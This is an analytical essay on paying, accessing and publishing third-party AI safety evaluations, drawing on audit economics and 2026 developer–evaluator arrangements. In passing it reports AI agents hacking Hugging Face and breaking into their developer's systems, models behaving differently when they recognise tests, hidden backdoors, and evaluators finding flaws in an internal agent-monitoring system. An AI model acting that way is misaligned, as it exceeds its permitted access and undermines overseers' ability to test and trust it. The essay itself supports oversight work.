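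*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, also models raters that can distort their findings. In their model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single one, because the borrower can shop between them for the better rating. Agencies inflate ratings more in boom times and when more investors are trusting. They discuss a remedy that would make the borrower pay before seeing the rating and require every rating to be published. Upfront payment alone isn't enough, as shown by the New York employers who paid for bias audits and then withheld them.

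### When a reputation is worth more than a favour

The usual defence of evaluators whose clients pay them is that lying would ruin them, but this threat deters lying only if the expected loss from exposure exceeds the gain from a favourable report. Suppose a favourable report brings an evaluator an extra 2 million, and exposure as dishonest would cost it 30 million in future income. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 1.5 million, so inflating the report is profitable. At 10%, the expected loss is 3 million, so it isn't. The break-even point is just under 7%.

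The chance of exposure may be quite low for AI evaluators, because few outsiders can repeat a test that relied on confidential access and the developer may replace the model within months. Honesty can also cost an evaluator future work. If an unfavourable report carries a one-in-five chance of losing later contracts worth 10 million, the gain from inflating rises from 2 million to 4 million, and the chance of exposure has to exceed 13% to deter it.

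*Rating the Raters* (2009), by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, analyses the same trade-off and finds that reputation keeps a rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. A rater that depends on those products is sometimes too lax, and it is most lax when its reputation is very good. In Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005), a certifier refuses a bribe if it expects to earn more by staying in business, so honest certification requires high fees and plenty of customers. This favours a few large certifiers, whereas Lizzeri's result favours competition. Strausz's result is worrying for a field of small evaluators, because a firm with 10 million of future income to lose would have inflated the report in the example even at a 10% chance of exposure.

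### Evidence from pollution audits

The best experiment on paying auditors was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports on a two-year trial that randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system.

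Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement. Technicians then re-measured a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the researchers checked some of those readings too.

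Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

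Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made most of the cuts. Because the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, it can't show how much each contributed.

Some of this should carry over to AI. A client that can choose and dismiss its evaluator puts pressure on that evaluator, whatever it measures. Re-measurement would also make dishonesty unprofitable in the reputation example. If a second evaluator repeated a fifth of all tests and caught every inflated report among them, dishonesty would gain 2 million and have an expected cost of 6 million. If it caught only half of them, the expected cost would be 3 million, still more than the gain.

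Other features of Gujarat have no equivalent in AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument, but evaluators don't agree on how to measure whether a model is deceptive, so two honest evaluators may reach different results. The law required the factories to accept audits, while most AI developers can refuse them. Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors. AI has a few dozen evaluators, often with different specialities, so random assignment might send a biosecurity group to examine a hacking risk. The factories cut their emissions because the regulator could punish them for exceeding a legal limit. Most AI hazards have no such limit, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour much less.

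Credit ratings provide evidence on the effect of payment alone, although not from an experiment. Moody's began charging borrowers for bond ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds on which it could expect larger fees.

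### Paying for what auditors find

If developers' money makes evaluators too lenient, a government might offer them a reward for each unsafe company they catch. Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, warns that this can destroy the market for good audits. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must use an auditor. Auditors choose between careful work, which is expensive, and cursory work, which never catches an unsafe company. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to develop safely, but the government can't tell the auditors apart.

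Suppose careful work costs an auditor 1 more per company than cursory work and catches 60% of unsafe companies, and the government pays 3 for each catch. If companies stayed unsafe, careful auditors would earn an average reward of 1.8 per company, which is more than the extra cost. But companies behave safely when they know the auditor will be careful, so a careful auditor catches nobody and loses 1. A cursory auditor earns nothing and loses nothing. Auditors therefore choose cursory work, and companies stay unsafe. A flat payment to every auditor doesn't help, because cursory auditors receive it too and have lower costs.

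Bova recommends "Vigilant Incentives", which pay every auditor unless the government finds that the auditor missed something it should have detected. With the same numbers, a careful auditor whose company behaves safely earns 3 − 1 = 2. A cursory auditor keeps the 3 only if nobody discovers what it missed, so careful work is the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds one third. The government therefore has to monitor the AI market closely itself, which requires the expertise it hoped to hire.

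The model has two other drawbacks. When a technology's risks are actually low, strict auditors slow companies down for little benefit, though in Bova's analysis they do so less than direct government regulation would under the same uncertainty. Good incentives also help less when about ten companies dominate the AI market; only a handful of developers build the most advanced models.

Journalists and other commentators have to pay for their own investigations. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models them as self-interested players who gain reputation for correct advice and lose it for wrong advice. A commentator can either pay to find out whether a developer is safe or guess. Let *b* be the reputational gain from correct advice, *w* the loss from wrong advice, *c* the cost of investigating and *p* the chance that a guess is wrong. Investigating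 earns *b* − *c*, and guessing earns (1 − *p*)*b* − *pw* on average, so investigating is better when *p*(*b* + *w*) > *c*. If *b* and *w* are both 10 and *c* is 4, commentators investigate only if a guess would be wrong more than 20% of the time.

All of this assumes that the public follows the advice. If nobody does, an investigator loses 4. The model also treats the chance of a wrong guess as fixed. In practice, a commentator who calls everything safe will rarely be wrong when most developers are safe, so developers' good behaviour weakens the commentator's reason to investigate, just as it does for auditors whom a government pays for each violation they find. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models from OpenAI and Mistral play the four roles, but the models' choices are poor evidence of what editors or regulators would do.

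### Who pays AI evaluators now

AI evaluators differ widely on whether to accept money from developers. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR took no payment for this, in line with its standard policy. It can do without payment because it has donors, who pledged roughly $71 million in 2026. An earlier fundraising post by elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading developers.

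Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the developers it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should become an established industry. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most direct incentives, but Apollo still has an interest in being hired again.

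According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI from inside a developer. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

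On the day Anthropic's choice of Accenture was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they examine. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's other minimum conditions, that developers neither own nor govern the evaluator and that no reward depends on its findings. By any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet the condition about other business.

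Reputation theory gives some reason to trust a firm of Accenture's size. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be a fraction of 1%, and a scandal could cost it far more elsewhere. But Mathis and colleagues' argument applies only if the firm's other income doesn't depend on the rating, and some of Accenture's comes from helping clients use Anthropic's models. A damning report could hurt those sales as well. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen was also large and had a long-standing reputation, and it collapsed soon after Enron did.

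Venture capitalists fund other evaluators, including Vals AI, and expect fast growth. A young evaluator can grow fastest by selling to the companies whose models it ranks, but selling to deployers would give it a stronger incentive to be accurate. CNBC quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who worries that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom campaigns for a government licensing scheme, so it has an interest in that argument.

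Nobody seems to have published a comparison of paid and unpaid evaluations of the same AI model. The case against paid evaluation in AI therefore rests on theory and on the record of other industries.

### Conflicts that remain without a fee

An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on developers for access to their models. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Elizabethbarnes' post listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. Brundage and colleagues add that developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator may soften its conclusions to keep its access to the next model. Developers also choose their reviewers, a concern that experts raised in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Losing access could be worse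 for a small nonprofit than losing a fee, because donors can replace the money but can't provide access to the model.

Evaluators' staff have interests of their own. Many come from AI companies and may hold shares that they can't sell for years. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about staff who later take jobs at the companies they examined. The risk to reputation deters an employee less than it deters the organisation. If an inflated report costs the evaluator 30 million, most of that loss falls on colleagues and donors, while the report's author may already be working for the developer.

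The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, to deal with such conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has many gaps. It says that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review but are not expressly barred from being controlled by one, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier article by Bak-Coleman pointed to people who move around the field, such as the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. But such people also bring expertise, and a long ban on former developer staff would leave a very small profession with fewer people who know how the models work. Recusal and a waiting period would lose less of that expertise.

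Donors can have interests too. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose charitable holdings include Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to a foundation and bring "no personal benefit". The donors METR names on its website include neither his foundation, Good Ventures, nor the associated grant-maker Coefficient Giving, but the list is only partial. METR has also publicly called Anthropic's evidence for one of its risk claims inadequate, which a captured reviewer would have been less likely to do. A full list of donors, with their holdings in AI companies, would settle the factual part of the dispute.

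Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, is an example of fuller disclosure. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025, so readers can see that Epoch relies heavily on one donor. Epoch's earlier experience shows why the timing of disclosure also matters. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. The late disclosure didn't make the score wrong, but it dismayed some of the mathematicians who had written problems, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open.

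### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer: insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, and the businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on how well these options work. The table compares them with the two that already exist. Who chooses the evaluator matters at least as much as who pays, since a developer that can choose its evaluator can still look for a lenient one.

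| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The money is available now | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donors | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | The evaluator has no fee to lose | Gifts are unpredictable, and a few donors may dominate |
| All developers, through a levy | The fund | One developer can't punish one evaluator | Developers may influence the fund |
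| Insurers | The insurer | Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about the losses they cover |
| Deployers | Deployers | They want to know which model is safest for them | Others can read a public report free |
| Government | A regulator or public institute | It can make evaluation compulsory | It may favour its own country's AI industry |

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed proposal for the levy. The leading developers would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. The largest contribution would be more than three times everything METR received in 2024. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel. The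 proposal is modeled on the German inspection body TÜV, which began as a joint association that more than 20 local business owners set up to inspect boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

The boiler owners had a strong reason to want strict inspections, because an explosion could kill them or their workers and wreck their premises. AI developers bear much less of the harm their models do to outsiders, so they might prefer a lenient fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, should provide the first money, which makes the independence of the nonprofit's board especially important. Rotation would also be difficult while only one or two evaluators can test for a particular hazard.

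Insurers have the clearest financial interest in accuracy, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that will pay out at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion, so it has no reason to pay for a test that tells those two cases apart. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can cope with global AI risks, and they think developers must first face clear liability for the harm, since a developer without liability has nothing to insure.

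Funding from deployers works best when the evaluator's reports stay private. Credit-rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. A common explanation for why they stopped is that photocopiers let investors share the ratings without paying. An evaluator that publishes its findings has the same problem, because deployers can read them for free. Whether or not the reports are published, deployers would commission few tests of harm to third parties.

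A government can pay for tests of external harm and give the results to everyone, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, which had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff at the start of 2026. But a government that is trying to attract AI companies, or buying from them, has reasons to want a reassuring report. A public fund could reduce that pressure by following Gujarat's example and assigning qualified evaluators at random, paying them a fixed fee, and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests, though developers would still have to give the evaluators access.

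## What must an evaluator be allowed to see and to publish?

Even a financially independent evaluator can conclude only what its access supports. Someone with an ordinary subscription can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but can't show that the underlying model is unable to give one. To find out whether training rewarded bad behaviour, or what a developer's agents do inside the company, an evaluator needs records that only the developer has. The developer decides who sees them and usually has some say over what the evaluator publishes.

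### What each level of access can establish

Most outside testers have black-box access, which means they send a model requests and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data. White-box access gives them access to the whole model, including the internal activity that produces an answer, which they can read and alter.

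Black-box tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator that runs it 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out only rates above 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 500 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 incidents in a million uses. Grey-box access to the model's output probabilities can sometimes avoid this problem. If the dangerous act comes down to answering "yes", the model's probability for that word gives the rate without any sampling.

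A model that refuses to help with a weapon may lack the knowledge or may only have learned to decline. A developer can settle this by giving evaluators a version without refusal training, which still counts as black-box access. Hidden behaviour is harder to find. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internal activity uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could undermine safety assurance based on those tests, according to a paper listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*. An evaluator who suspects that a model is behaving well because it is being tested needs to look inside it or read records of its behaviour outside tests.

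Charnock and colleagues think that access to the model, information and time cannot replace one another. A complete list of the training data probably won't reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. Full access to the model is of little use without time to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluator never tested.

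| What the evaluator can examine | What it can establish | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Harmful answers that users can already get | What the model could do without its filters |
| An unreleased model with safeguards off | Roughly what the model can do | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| Word probabilities, and retraining | More exact rates, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | Behaviour that only shows in the model's internal activity |
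| The model's internal activity | Some behaviour that questions don't bring out | Why the model learned it, and how staff use the model |
| Training and monitoring records | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and what the model did in real use | Whatever the developer didn't record |
| Staff, in private | What the records omit, and which records to ask for | Whether a recollection is right, unless a record confirms it |

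Evaluators who can't see a piece of evidence can ask the developer for a written statement about it. OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. An attestation makes lying riskier because it commits the company to a definite claim, but it can't reveal a problem the evaluator didn't think to ask about. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) combined written answers with existing internal documents and interviews with key employees, so it could compare what staff said with what the company had already written.

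### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers have real reasons to limit all this. Word probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. Criminals would like to have the unfiltered models that testers use, and a tester who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models earlier that year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than the developers whose secrets it keeps.

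Evaluators and developers can reduce these risks. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to unreleased models by codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Each evaluation also has its own copy of the testing code, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work through an interface, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers. They also suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging everything they open. They note that other industries already use many of these precautions with auditors, and conclude that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the risks.

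Such precautions protect better against theft than against evaluators using what they remember. According to Reuters, developers worry that evaluators working on their premises could take what they learn to a rival. One person familiar with the talks said the proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators, and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Staff would find it harder to speak frankly to an evaluator while being watched. A ban on working at two developers at once would hurt the field a good deal, since few people have the skills. Anthropic's arrangement with METR uses a narrower restriction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

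Precautions against leaks don't help when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Developers keep the computing power used in a training run secret from rivals, but that figure would also show everyone else how quickly the technology is advancing. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The usual compromise is to show the fact to the evaluator but not the public, so readers have to trust the evaluator's account of what is missing.

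### The price of being invited back

An evaluator that cares only about the public may still go easy on a developer to keep its access. Suppose a blunt report would be worth 10 to the public and a milder one 6. The evaluator expects three more visits, each worth 8, and thinks a blunt report adds a 25% chance of losing all three. Bluntness then gains 4 but loses 6 on average, so the evaluator softens the report. If readers come to expect softened reports and discount the findings, so that each later visit is worth only 4, the expected loss falls to 3 and the blunt report becomes the better choice. A guaranteed right to return would remove that loss.

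The developer can also threaten to invite a different evaluator. Evaluators can weaken that threat by agreeing on minimum terms, and the September letter can be read as an attempt to do so. It objected to evaluators having other significant business with a developer, and asked that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by the time Reuters described it.

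The older terms were much less favorable to evaluators. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with later testers. Under one excerpt, anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. A tester would therefore need permission to mention misbehavior in an early version of a model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular had all published after such a review. Checking facts with the developer catches mistakes, but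 a right of approval also lets the developer block publication for other reasons.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of the full text, and that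 evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the companies' replies seem to contradict them, but the sources' account of the companies' initial positions is quite believable. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI had published contracts with such a right a year earlier.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review under pressure followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the review's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies.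 The reviewers could therefore report what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly or was fixing the right things.

OpenAI first invited the reviewers for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two days in early August to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data, and for two more in mid-August to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. If the review had ended as planned, they would have missed some of the most useful evidence. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read in the time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000.

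OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of these, and they paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets. They stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, covering events before and after the attack. The reviewers had not seen that account and could not confirm its claims.

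Wijk and colleagues also admit to the kind of calculation in the example above. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and they write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. This admission makes them more credible, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. They were also worried about more than losing OpenAI's goodwill, because other developers were watching how OpenAI fared.

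A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI, not the reviewers, for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash. The board doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, so an airline can't end its access by withdrawing one.

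A second exercise overlapped with the first and produced much less for the public to read. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the laptops they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers weren't free to disclose any removals. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes.

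### The terms agreed in 2026

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each of the four developers it assessed, and each developer approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The developers had no other editorial control, so they could not change METR's conclusions. METR also assessed the companies instead of a particular model, and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so no product launch depended on its findings.

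In October Anthropic set out three levels of access for evaluators in the post *An update on independent evaluators*, and in November OpenAI described its agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements with METR's earlier report.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Deliberate harm by agents inside the companies | Best internal models, with raw reasoning, and private information | Companies approve each non-public fact but not the conclusions |
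| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with office space, company laptops and internal tools | No veto; redactions only in narrow, agreed categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models secretly resist control | Chosen models, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
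| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Chosen models, tests, results and staff | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

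METR has by far the widest remit of any evaluator at Anthropic, but NDTV reports that it still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share details when the need is strong enough. That exception could matter a lot, because evaluators now learn much about a model from the reasoning it writes out, and an architecture that moved more of that reasoning out of readable text would weaken their methods.

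Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that METR may publicly describe any redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. A redaction that nobody may mention protects a developer as silence protects a seller in Dye's theory. If the evaluator can disclose the redaction, readers know that something is missing, and if it can also say whether the redaction was justified, they can tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.

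Evaluators don't always use that opportunity fully, and a check on redactions can miss evidence that was never in the draft. When Anthropic published its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its report on automated research, but that report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

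Apollo's terms at OpenAI are in between. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. In the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects that conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the employee had said.

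Evaluators also differ on payment. METR refuses it, and Apollo charges for its work. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result. Goodfire is in the most awkward position because its work is mainly a service to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but they are weak evidence for outsiders that the models are safe.

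### Did OpenAI deliver what it promised?

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

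OpenAI concedes part of the criticism in a footnote to its own post, which describes METR's assignment as less expansive than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is hardly a neutral critic, but the gap between the proposal and the agreement is evident from OpenAI's and METR's own statements.

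The narrow scope may matter more than the missing messages. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Each will answer a technical question that OpenAI agreed to, and the answers could all be reassuring even if the company were ignoring one of its commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems much better. That is reasonable, but it makes it more important for outsiders to check whether the internal processes work.

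These are pilots, and a short, narrow assessment is still more than most developers allow. Transluce, for example, has six weeks now, and both sides plan about eight more in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect releases. But the prospect of better terms can give evaluators a reason to be gentle. Anthropic says it will consider giving the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after it has finished its current review. SecureBio therefore has the most to gain from Anthropic's goodwill while Anthropic can still block its report. Anthropic itself says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, so its lowest level doesn't yet meet its own standard. Setting a date for the wider rights, whatever the review finds, would remove SecureBio's incentive to be gentle.

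Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. The examiners also publish very little, because they report in confidence to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR has no such power, so its influence on Anthropic depends much more on what it may tell the public.

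### Employees who talk to evaluators

Formal access does little for evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether that was the real reason, or a good one, without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Companies need to be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, but whatever the merits of this case, the dismissals may lead other employees to tell the next evaluator less.

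All three former employees consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access, and he said nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance because they just lost their jobs, but they also know better than anyone outside OpenAI which records an evaluator would need.

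Private interviews would protect employees better than a list of approved contacts, but they would also make leaks harder to trace, a real drawback for the company. As a compromise, the company could let evaluators talk to anyone in private and check only what they later want to publish. Anthropic comes fairly close to this. Except in categories it has put off limits, it encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

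### Evaluators who come uninvited

Anyone can test a public product without asking its developer. Testers who have signed no agreement with the developer have no invitation to lose, and the developer can't redact their findings. The consumer group that questioned the Kumma teddy bear needed only the toy. But these testers have the least access. Charnock and colleagues point out that filters on the public product can hide what the model is capable of, limits on the number of requests can make samples too small, and any warning comes after the release.

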